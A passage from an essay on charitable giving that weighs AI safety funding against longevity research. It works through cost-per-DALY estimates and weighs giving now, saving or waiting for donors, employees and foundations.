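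Donors can't carry it out, however, because the $200 billion belongs to companies and investors who expect to profit from AI and won't move it to longevity research at a charity's request. A donor who moves $1 million from AI safety to longevity research doesn't change the industry's budget, but leaves the people trying to make its products safe with $1 million less. A donor who wants society to spend less on building AI would do better to support the groups campaigning for that, such as PauseAI US.

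## What more money would do in longevity research

The case for moving money out of AI safety depends on what that money would achieve in longevity research. Estimates of current funding for longevity research differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on whether they include work on the diseases of old age.

### Ageing and the diseases of old age

The Division of Aging Biology at the US National Institute on Aging, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funds research into why bodies age. Published figures for its budget differ. *Realigning for Impact* (2026), a white paper from the advocacy group Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, puts it at $346 million a year, or 0.71 per cent of NIH's $48.7 billion. The *Petition to Increase Appropriations to the National Institute on Aging* gives $440 million.

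Research on single diseases gets far more money. A bill that a Senate committee approved in July 2025 would give dementia research $3.9 billion a year, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Senate Appropriations Approves $100 Million Increase for Alz Research* (2025). That is 11 times the white paper's figure for the biology of ageing.

A cancer drug removes one cause of death, but the patient's heart and brain go on ageing. A treatment that slowed ageing would delay many diseases at once, so supporters think funding should shift from individual diseases to ageing. But some research on ageing is already counted as disease research. For example, the National Cancer Institute funds studies of senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and build up with age, and classifies the studies as cancer research. Nobody has added up the spending on all such work, although the Alliance for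 Longevity Initiatives doubts that the total would change its conclusion.

The National Institute on Aging's budget can mislead too. Its *Budget Authority by Activity* estimates that, of about $900 million in outside grants in 2009, $178 million went to the biology of ageing and more than twice as much to neuroscience. Counting all of those grants as research on the biology of ageing would overstate the figure about fivefold.

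The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives wants research on the biology of ageing to get $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion a year. Its white paper bases this range on a formula that gives 50 per cent of the weight to disease burden, 30 per cent to whether the thing studied causes many diseases, and 20 per cent to the chance of useful treatments within 10 to 15 years. Ageing is almost certain to score highly on the second criterion, and the paper doesn't show how the scores produce the dollar figures. A heavy disease burden also shows only that success would be valuable, not how much closer another dollar would bring it.

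The group's practical proposal is smaller. Eight joint programmes with other NIH institutes would share $265 million a year, with no new money from Congress. Some of that would go to relabelled work that the institutes already fund, so the gain for ageing research could be well below $265 million.

Government funding could also shrink. The White House proposed cutting the National Institute on Aging's budget by about 40 per cent for 2026, according to the Alliance for Aging Research. A cut of that size to the institute's biology division would remove about $138 million a year.

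### Private companies

Altos Labs, a company that tries to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion in committed money, nearly nine times the biology division's annual budget. Its backers reportedly include Jeff Bezos, according to The Pharma Letter's *Altos Labs launches with $3B financing and Hal Barron as CEO*. Altos Labs' *About* page describes its mission as reversing disease, injury and disability. The company has said almost nothing about its results, so outsiders can't tell what the $3 billion has achieved.

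NewLimit, co-founded by Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, raised $130 million in 2025 and another $435 million in June 2026, according to BioSpace's *NewLimit snags $435M after seeing age reversal in human liver cells*. Sam Altman of OpenAI has put about €157 million into a third company, Retro Biosciences, according to Dr. Web's *NewLimit sammelt 378 Mio. Euro für KI-Altersforschung* (2026). A fourth, Life Biosciences (2026), announced $80 million in April.

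These sums come to about $3.8 billion. Spread over ten years, that would be $380 million a year, slightly more than the biology division gets. But the money belongs to investors who expect a return, and it pays for treatments the companies hope to sell.

### A cost-effectiveness estimate from 2018

Hourglass Magazine (2018) published a worked estimate, *Cost-effectiveness of aging research*, which also appeared on the EA Forum. Its author ran a non-profit that tests anti-ageing treatments. The estimate measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

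As a benchmark, the author chose a hypothetical treatment that delays age-related disease by ten years from the age of 50, so that 60-year-olds have the disease risk of today's 50-year-olds. For each age group, she multiplies the number of people by the difference between their disease burden and that of people ten years younger. The total is about 177 million DALYs a year worldwide, roughly a quarter of the burden of age-related disease. She thought global poverty would probably be the better cause if the same money bought a delay of only one year.

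She puts current spending on research into ageing itself at $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion a year, or about $104 billion if all research on age-related disease is included.

The last step uses Cotton-Barratt's model for problems of unknown difficulty. It assumes that nobody knows whether a solution will take twice the money spent so far or a thousand times as much, and that each doubling of the total is equally likely to bring success. Let z be the money spent so far, y some larger total, and p the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. If every doubling has the same chance, the chance per dollar when total spending is s must be k/s, for some constant k. Adding this up from z to y gives k ln(y/z), which has to equal p. So k = p/ln(y/z), and if success is worth B, the next dollar is worth

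kB/z = pB / (z ln(y/z)).

The constant k measures how tractable the problem is. It depends on the logarithm of y/z, so even large disagreements about difficulty change it only modestly. If solving the problem takes 1,000 times the money spent so far rather than 10 times, the next dollar is worth a third as much.

Hourglass Magazine takes its optimistic forecast from Aubrey de Grey of the SENS Research Foundation and its pessimistic one from a panel of UK experts. It doesn't give p and y separately for either forecast, only a range for k of 0.1 to 1, with an average of 0.56. Dividing $104 billion by 0.56 × 177 million gives its higher published cost, $1,050 per DALY. Its lower cost, $42 per DALY, implies spending of about $4.2 billion. The other rows of the table repeat the calculation with k at 0.1 and 1.

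| Forecast | k | Cost per DALY, counting only ageing research | Counting all research on age-related disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | $24 | $590 |
| Average | 0.56 | $42 | $1,050 |
| Pessimistic | 0.1 | $235 | $5,900 |

The forecasts change the answer by a factor of ten, and the choice of what to count changes it by a factor of 25. One commenter argued for the broader count because de Grey's programme relies on advances in cancer research, stem cells and genetic engineering. The author accepted that stem cells and genetic engineering were important, but thought cancer research should not count, since most cancer treatments do nothing to slow ageing. Counting a tenth of the disease research would raise the average cost from $42 to about $145.

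Even the average forecast is optimistic. Its k of 0.56 could mean a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 2.4 times z, and the optimistic k of 1 requires certain success before spending reaches 2.8 times z. Another commenter guessed that a ten-year delay would cost at least $1 trillion, far more than the author expected success to cost. If $1 trillion bought a 50% chance of success, k would be about 0.09 and the cost would be about $260 per DALY, slightly worse than the pessimistic forecast.

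The estimate also uses one year's spending for z, which Cotton-Barratt defines as all the money spent so far. If the field had already spent 20 times its yearly budget, and nothing else changed, $42 would become $840. But the estimate counts only one year of benefit from a treatment that people would presumably use for decades. The first shortcut makes the figure too low and the second makes it too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

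Hourglass Magazine compares its results for ageing research with malaria nets, which it says cost $437.50 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted. But its own inputs, $1,965 for about eight DALYs, give a cost of $246 per DALY. At that price, ageing research still looks nearly six times as cost-effective as nets on the average forecast, but only about equal on the pessimistic one.

Longevity research compares less favourably with AI safety. At the last section's illustrative rate, where $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, AI safety buys a year of life for about $3 when it spends $1 billion a year. Longevity research, at $42 per year of healthy life, costs 14 times as much. If AI safety's returns fall in proportion to its spending, donors should switch to longevity research when that spending reaches about $14 billion a year. If a year of healthy life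 costs $1,050 instead, they should wait until it reaches about $340 billion a year. Private investment since 2018 has probably raised z, which would raise both figures.

### The claim that $5,500 buys a second

The 2026 article puts the cost of ending ageing a year sooner at $173.4 billion. The writer got this figure by multiplying $5,500, the cost of preventing one malaria death, by the 31.5 million seconds in a year. It isn't based on any study of what the research would cost, and the writer took it as obvious that this much money would end ageing a year sooner.

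Dividing the sum into seconds is reasonable if returns fall. It can also work when projects need large amounts of money at once. If a trial needs $50 million, a gift of $5,500 has a small chance of completing the budget, and on average that chance may be worth the gift's share of the trial's benefit. The calculation fails when something other than money limits progress. If researchers have to follow patients for ten years, neither another $5,500 nor another $1 billion will shorten the wait.

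One way to test the $173.4 billion is to suppose that the field will succeed once its total spending reaches some unknown amount. An extra $5,500 today means that it gets there slightly sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast the field is spending by then:

- At $4.2 billion a year, $5,500 is 41 seconds of spending.
- At $104 billion a year, it is 1.7 seconds.
- At $173.4 billion a year, it is exactly one second.

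So the claim holds if success is certain and the field is spending less than $173.4 billion a year when it succeeds. If this research has only a 10 per cent chance of ever defeating ageing, the limit drops to about $17 billion a year. Spending could easily pass that, because the first treatment that clearly slowed ageing in people would attract many investors. An early gift might still matter more than this suggests if it helped produce that first success.

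In the article's fallback estimate, a second costs 60 times as much and a year costs $10.4 trillion. Ageing research is then as cost-effective as malaria nets, but only because the article assumes that saving an adult from ageing adds 6,000 years of life and saving a child from malaria adds 100.

This price for a complete cure is therefore plausible on some assumptions and far too low on others. Hourglass Magazine's ten-year delay is a much more modest goal, but achieving it would still be an enormous success. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows ageing throughout the human body.

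### What slows the research

Suppose researchers give a drug to 1,000 people in their sixties and a placebo to another 1,000. If 1 per cent of the placebo group die each year, about 30 will die in three years. Cutting deaths by a fifth would be a remarkable result, but it would mean only six fewer deaths, a gap that chance alone often produces. A convincing trial therefore needs many more people, many more years, or both.

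Researchers hope to shorten trials with *ageing clocks*, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in their blood. If a clock reliably predicted later illness and death, a trial could finish in months. In a recent trial of the drug rentosertib in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, six protein-based clocks showed signs of a younger biological age. But Garth (2026) points out in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that it is hard to separate slower ageing from successful treatment of the disease. Illness can change the same proteins that the clocks measure, so patients might look younger on the clocks simply because their lungs had improved. A trial in older people without the disease would be more informative.

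Better measures would help every later trial. A company that paid for them would share the benefit with its competitors, so they are a natural use for public or charitable money. AFAR, the American Federation for Aging Research, reports that the president's budget request for 2027 includes $25 million for the National Institute on Aging to support such biomarkers. That is less than 6 per cent of what NewLimit raised in its latest round.

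Companies usually test their treatments on a particular disease, which gives patients, doctors and insurers a reason to use or pay for them. Life Biosciences is working on partial reprogramming, which switches on three genes to make old or damaged cells behave like younger ones. Its first human trial began in early 2026 in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests safety but also measures vision, and the company has not reported results yet. NewLimit originally expected to need more than a decade to reach a human trial, but now plans to begin one in 2027 with a treatment for the liver. However, its evidence of reversed ageing comes from liver cells in a laboratory.

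If these trials succeed, they will show that reprogramming can help an eye or a liver, but not whether it can make a whole person age more slowly. A company with a profitable eye treatment may be in no hurry to find out.

It is less clear whether the field is short of researchers. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives describes ageing researchers in the disease institutes as isolated, with no joint funding calls, but this concerns how research is organised as much as how many researchers there are. Many academic scientists depend on government grants, so a sudden cut could leave trained researchers without funding. A donor could then help quickly by keeping a good laboratory open. When grants are stable, funding for beginners would take years to produce senior scientists, as it does in AI safety.

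### Where a small donor could give

Donors can't give $10,000 to Altos Labs, and the money wouldn't make any difference there if they could. Small donors are more likely to make a difference by funding useful work that no company can profit from.

Trials of cheap, familiar drugs are the clearest example of what more money could fund. When Hourglass Magazine's estimate appeared, researchers wanted to test whether metformin, an old diabetes drug, could delay the diseases of ageing. A commenter put the cost of such trials at tens of millions of dollars. Metformin is no longer under patent, so a company that proved it worked would have trouble earning the money back. The estimate's author replied that the planners had chosen metformin because it was safe and well studied, and that other treatments had larger effects in mice. A trial like this could be a good use of charity, but a small gift would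 help only if the organisers were close to their target or had other donors committed.

Mouse experiments are easier to fund. A company with one product has little reason to pay for work like the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation's test of eight treatments together. The SENS Research Foundation divided ageing into seven kinds of damage and chose projects to repair each one. The appeal *Why SENS makes sense* argues that repair could make people biologically younger, whereas most research on ageing aims only to slow it down. That is a reason to like the foundation's strategy, but donors also need to know which experiment needs money and who else might fund it.

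The American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR) has supported early-career scientists for more than 40 years, and many of them now lead the field. A donor to AFAR is backing scientists rather than one theory of ageing. The gift does the most good if it pays for a researcher who would otherwise have left the field, and the least if that researcher would have won a government grant anyway.

Donors can also ask longevity charities GiveWell's old question about what they would do at several levels of funding. An answer such as "two more groups of mice, starting in March" is easy to check, unlike a promise to speed up the end of ageing. Small donors can probably find a longevity charity with a real use for their money, but the case for any particular charity depends on these answers, because neither cost-effectiveness estimate covers individual organisations.

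## Whether to give now, save or wait

A donor who hears that billions of dollars are coming to AI safety may wait to see whether the field still needs the money. Several donors have instead given more, because they expect a dollar to do less good once the billions arrive.

### Giving before the large donors

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) imagines that he has $200,000 to give and that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives half each year, it gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 therefore adds 9 per cent to the charity's income if he gives it this year, but only 1 per cent if he waits. With logarithmic returns, it does nearly nine times as much good this year as next. Even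 if returns diminish at the slowest rate considered earlier (e = 0.375), it does more than twice as much.

He also argues that early money helps organisations prepare to use later money. Outside AI safety, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people's mobile phones, is doing this. KSL reports that GiveDirectly raised investment this year to supply many more phones before new donors appear. An AI safety group might prepare by hiring a head of operations.

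When Kaufman wrote, a prediction market's median forecast was that Anthropic would go public in June 2027. It went public seven months earlier. Giving to AI safety also grew in 2026, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3 depending on the estimate, so a gift in December 2025 probably did more good than the same gift a year later. But most of the growth came from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, not from Anthropic's staff.

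That makes the argument weaker today. A large funder that expects richer donors next year has the same reason to give early, and Coefficient Giving is already spending faster partly for that reason. As one reader of Kaufman's post pointed out, large funders should move money between years until the last dollar does about as much good in each year. The closer they come to doing so, the less a small donor gains by giving early.

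The argument also applies only to groups that the new donors will like. PauseAI US may be just as short of money in 2028 as it is now, so its supporters can't use this argument as a reason to give now rather than later. The best candidates for giving now are groups that will probably attract large donors but haven't yet.

It is hard to tell in advance which groups those are. Todd listed MIRI among the places that Good Ventures had stopped funding. According to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI asked for $6 million in December 2025 and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz then gave it $10 million. The December donors helped when MIRI was short of money, but if Moskovitz would have given anyway, their gifts may have provided only a few months of security.

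A version of the argument applies to people who expect to receive some of the wealth available for AI safety, or whose own fortunes rise and fall with it. According to the source that put this wealth at almost $100 billion in spring 2026, they should spend what they have now, because they will have more to give at the same time as everyone else.

Suppose Anthropic's shares will either double or halve next year, with equal probability, and that AI safety spending will double or halve with them. A donor who keeps $100,000 of the shares gains 25 per cent on average. If the shares double, the donor has $200,000, but with logarithmic returns to spending, each dollar does half as much good. If they halve, the donor has $50,000 and each dollar does twice as much good. The gift does as much good as before in both cases, so the expected gain of 25 per cent doesn't make it more useful. An investment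 with the same average return but no connection to AI would let the gift do 56 per cent more good on average, because some of that money would still be available when other donors had lost theirs.

Spending won't follow one company's share price this closely. AI shares might also rise when AI is advancing fast, and safety work could be more valuable then. Even so, donors saving for AI safety have a good reason to hold something other than AI shares.

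### The case for saving

Saved money can grow, and the donor may know better how to use it in a few years. Transformer quotes Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, on the "ignorance gap" of technology workers who have had little time to study the problems they might fund. Some uses for the money also don't exist yet, most importantly paying for AI systems to do reliable safety research.

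The strongest case for waiting comes from Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson. They think a donor who takes very powerful AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets don't yet reflect what AI will do. They would spend most charitable money during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems rapidly improve AI.

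A tenfold gain is worth less if other donors make it too. The founders and staff of Anthropic would also be about ten times richer, and if AI safety spending rose tenfold, logarithmic returns would mean that each extra dollar did a tenth as much good, cancelling the whole gain. So the case for saving depends heavily on whether an intelligence explosion brings new uses for money, possibly including AI labour, that can absorb a great deal of it before their returns fall.

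Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from August 2026, replies that useful work takes time. A training programme that starts now can have several years of graduates by 2030, and a donor who waits can't make up for those years by giving more. Manifund also suggests spending on elections, which it expects to cost $20 billion in 2026, and giving $100 million to its own regranting programme. Donors could spend money in these ways, but Manifund doesn't show that this would do more good than saving it for later.

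The two sides disagree less about current spending than their conclusions suggest. MacAskill wants donors to fund the opportunities they see now, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If that figure covers the whole field, donors have already passed it, since they may give $1.8 billion in 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees completely. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* quotes him as saying that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their charitable money as quickly as possible. Another reader of *Contra MacAskill* traces the dispute to a difference in values. MacAskill thinks that some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. On that view, money can still do a lot of good after the danger of extinction has passed, whereas someone who mainly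 wants to prevent extinction has to spend it before then.

### When a saved dollar is worth more

Saving for a year is better than giving now only if

(1 + r) × V(next year) > V(this year),

where r is the investment return and V is the good done by the next dollar given in that year. V has to include everything that changes over the year, such as other people's spending, what the donor learns, and the chance that it is too late to help.

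Suppose r is 20 per cent and returns are logarithmic. If the field's yearly spending doubles, next year's dollar does half as much good, so a saved dollar is worth 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 of a dollar given now. If spending stays flat, a saved dollar is worth 1.2 dollars given now. The table repeats the calculation for the other rates of diminishing returns.

| e | Saved dollar if spending doubles | If spending stays flat | Saving wins if spending grows by less than |
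|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 1.20 | 13% |

If spending doubles, giving now is better in every row. If it keeps growing by about 60 per cent a year, giving now is clearly better in the last three rows, and the first row is almost a tie. A 20 per cent investment return is also generous, as large American shares have historically returned about 8.5 per cent a year. At that rate, if the returns to spending are logarithmic, giving now is better as long as spending grows by more than 8.5 per cent a year.

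If spending doubles in a year, a donor whose giving has logarithmic returns would need to more than double their money in that year to justify saving it. The spring estimate claims that good investors can expect to do that, but doesn't base its advice to spend now on that claim.

Better knowledge could matter more than investment returns. A new donor who would pick grants twice as good after a year of study should wait even if spending doubles, because each saved dollar would then be worth 1.2 times as much as a dollar given now, instead of 0.6 times. An experienced donor with a trusted adviser can't expect to improve that much.

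On the other hand, even with flat spending, a one-in-six chance that the money never does any good cancels the 20 per cent return. The money might do no good because AI has already caused a catastrophe, or because the donor never gets round to giving it.

A donor can also save for longer than a year, and spending can fall as well as rise. A donor who had kept cash through 2022 could have funded good projects that lost FTX funding.

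### Models of the best spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion at the start. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest, which grows by 20 per cent a year at first and 8.5 per cent eventually. In the model, doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research (an e of 0.7). Research goes out of date slowly, but half of any influence disappears within about three years.

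The research and influence the funder has built up by the time AGI arrives determine the chance that AGI goes well. The relationship is S-shaped, so the first additions raise that chance only slightly, later ones raise it a lot, and beyond some point further additions make little difference.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and estimated that they were spending at most 3 per cent. The best rate this decade was about 35 per cent if AGI was likely to arrive around 2030 and hard to make safe, and roughly 5 to 7 per cent if it was equally hard but likely to arrive around 2050. When they varied nearly all the assumptions at once, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent, so the highest rates depend on AGI coming soon.

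Following the best schedule usually improved the outcome by 5 to 15 per cent compared with spending only the investment income. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found larger gains from correcting a wrong estimate of when AGI would arrive. A funder that had been almost certain AGI would arrive later, then learned it was coming soon, did 40 per cent better by changing its plans. A funder that made the opposite mistake gained 20 per cent by correcting it, which suggests that assuming too much time is worse than assuming too little.

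*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, in which all donors act as one and choose their spending once a decade. The model counts money left over after AGI as valuable, which ought to favour saving, but shorter timelines still lead to faster spending.

A reviewer who had worked on the same question thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was broadly right for someone who controls the entire budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numerical results unreliable. For example, the value of money spent during a last-minute warning seemed to depend on whether the model counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending during such a warning, so this error should not affect them.

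The reviewer also objected that real funders respond to one another, which makes the timing of donations a game like the one between GiveWell's Alice and Bob. Cook thought that donors worried about AI had similar enough goals for the simplification to work reasonably well.

Another reader doubted that the field could spend so much. If $40 billion to $100 billion is available, spending 25 to 35 per cent of it a year would mean $10 billion to $35 billion. The reader thought it would clearly be terrible to lower the funding bar that far, so the model had to be wrong somewhere. The field might get a reputation for extravagance or run out of good projects. Cook and Corlouer admit that returns in their model don't improve when a field grows gradually, although new grantmakers and organisations can make later money more useful.

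They also assume that charitable wealth grows smoothly, but since 2025 a few people have suddenly become very rich. They tried a version with new donors arriving and doubted that it would change the advice much. The $1.8 billion expected in 2026 is between 1.8 and 4.5 per cent of the estimated $40 billion to $100 billion. That is below their minimum, but donors can't yet sell most of the shares behind those estimates, so the field may be spending the money available to it much faster than 5 per cent a year.

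### Money that never arrives

A donor who gives early may be preparing for a windfall that doesn't come, because Anthropic's founders change their minds or its shares fall. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a reposted CBS report, cites research by the bank Truist on 32 of the largest stock market listings. In more than half of these listings, the share price fell by at least 50 per cent at some point in the first year, though some may have recovered.

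If the windfall never arrives, experiments that donors have already paid for will still have been done, but organisations that hired people in the expectation of more money face a greater risk. After FTX's money disappeared, one forum commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career changes that were hard to undo and made sense only while the money lasted. Donors can reduce this risk by paying for things that stay useful on a smaller budget, or by promising several years of support to any project that needs permanent staff.

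Founders can give something before the main restrictions end. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, that comes to about $1.9 billion before tax, slightly more than all donors are likely to give to AI safety this year. How much of it they give away in 2027 will be an early sign of how quickly they intend to give.

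Donors who save risk never giving the money away. Donor-advised funds make this easy because they set no deadline for grants. American donor-advised funds held over $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and more than a third of the accounts make no grants in a typical year. Some of those donors are surely saving on purpose, but others have probably just put off the decision.

These funds are still useful to a donor whose shares are all in one company. The donor can hand over shares while the price is high, let the fund sell them and buy something less risky, and choose charities later. A written plan, such as giving away a third of the balance each year, would help keep the donor from putting off the donations, especially if an adviser knows about it.

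Some opportunities also expire. *We need unhobbled donors* argued in 2026 that a dollar could buy things that year that it couldn't buy in 2028, such as influence on the midterm elections and on the Trump administration's early thinking about AI. The midterms are now over, so saved money can no longer affect them. The paper's other example was persuading talented young people to enter the field while they are choosing careers. That opportunity recurs each year, though people who start later have less time to gain experience.

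### Three donors

#### Someone who gives $5,000 a year

Investment returns hardly matter to this donor, since even a 20 per cent return on $5,000 is only $1,000. Tax is also a weak reason to wait. According to *Highly tax effective giving strategy for US based donors*, Americans who take the standard deduction can deduct only $1,000 of gifts from 2026, or $2,000 if married. For a single person taxed at 22 per cent, that saves $220. *Charitable tax deductions* discusses "bunching", which means giving several years' donations at once to exceed the standard deduction, but notes that even $10,000 of gifts isn't enough by itself. This donor would have to combine at least three years of giving or have other large deductions.

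The donor can't deduct the other $4,000 whoever receives it, so giving it to a candidate or a 501(c)(4) doesn't increase their tax. Kaufman says in the comments on *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that he and his wife have recently prioritised political donations.

A donor should give to AI safety now if they know of a small group or a candidate with a need they can check, or a group that large donors will probably discover soon. They should give to another cause now if the only AI safety groups they know already have large funders, or if they care most about animals or global poverty. Saving makes sense if they have no financial cushion or expect to know much more soon, perhaps because they are about to start work in the field.

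A few people in this position might make several years' donations early. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) reports that he and his wife gave away 81 per cent of their 2025 income, about $142,000, partly from savings. He reasons that savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well, so they help his family only if the world stays fairly normal, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely. But he estimates that the couple would still have about $1 million after paying off their house, plus rent from tenants. One reader with much smaller retirement savings found the post slightly worrying, and donors with so much less saved shouldn't copy him.

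#### An AI company employee with $5 million in shares

If the company is Anthropic, this employee can sell up to $500,000 of the shares now and most of the rest in the spring. Any other savings they planned to give eventually are worth giving now, because they and their colleagues will probably have much more to give next year.

The company match matters more than the choice of year. If the match is three to one, giving $100,000 of shares brings charities $400,000. An employee who invested the money and gave it later without a match would have to quadruple it to give as much, or double it if the match they gave up was one to one. The first thing to find out is which shares qualify and whether the match expires.

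The employee should give to AI safety now if their donation would be matched and they know a good group that could use the money this year. Their knowledge of the industry may help them recognise one. They should choose another cause if they think their colleagues will fund most of the good AI safety work, or if the work they most want to support is journalism or auditing by groups that won't take their money. Someone who rates longevity research half as highly as AI safety funded at $1 billion a year might switch to longevity as early as 2027.

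Saving is reasonable for an employee who hasn't had time to study the options, as long as they set a date for deciding. Once they can transfer their shares, they could put them in a donor-advised fund and sell most of them there. If they kept all $5 million in Anthropic, the amount they could give would rise and fall with the field's funding, so they would have the least to give when the field is short of money.

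#### A foundation

A large foundation spends enough to change the value of the next dollar, so it has to plan its budget over many years. Suppose it is the field's only funder, returns are logarithmic, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that money stops being useful, for example because AI has arrived. The best plan is then to spend 10 per cent of what it has each year, or $2 billion if it has $20 billion. If the chance is 3 per cent, it should spend 3 per cent, or $600 million. The investment return doesn't change the share it should spend, because a higher return leaves more money for later but makes each later dollar less valuable in the same proportion.

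Real foundations give alongside other donors. If others are likely to add billions of dollars a year from 2028, a foundation has reason to spend more than 10 per cent before then and less afterwards. It should do so in AI safety if its staff are still turning away good proposals for lack of time or money, and if the organisations it funds are hiring roughly as planned. If those organisations are piling up unspent grants, the foundation should slow down. It should move money to another cause once its weakest AI safety grants do less good than the best grants it could make elsewhere, now or later.

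A foundation can also work out the weakest grant worth making today by comparing it with a fallback use for saved money. One possible fallback is masks for every American, a proposal in *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*. Suppose a use like this will still be available next year and will do a tenth as much good per dollar as an average grant does now. If savings grow by 20 per cent over the year, each dollar saved will do at least 0.12 times as much good as a dollar given to an average grant today. The foundation should therefore turn down any current grant that would do less good per dollar than that.

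A foundation can also promise money now and pay it later. If it guarantees an organisation's income until 2029, the organisation can hire permanent staff while the unpaid part stays invested. A foundation whose wealth is in AI shares should sell enough of them to cover the promise, because a crash could otherwise leave it unable to pay, along with the other donors who might have replaced it.
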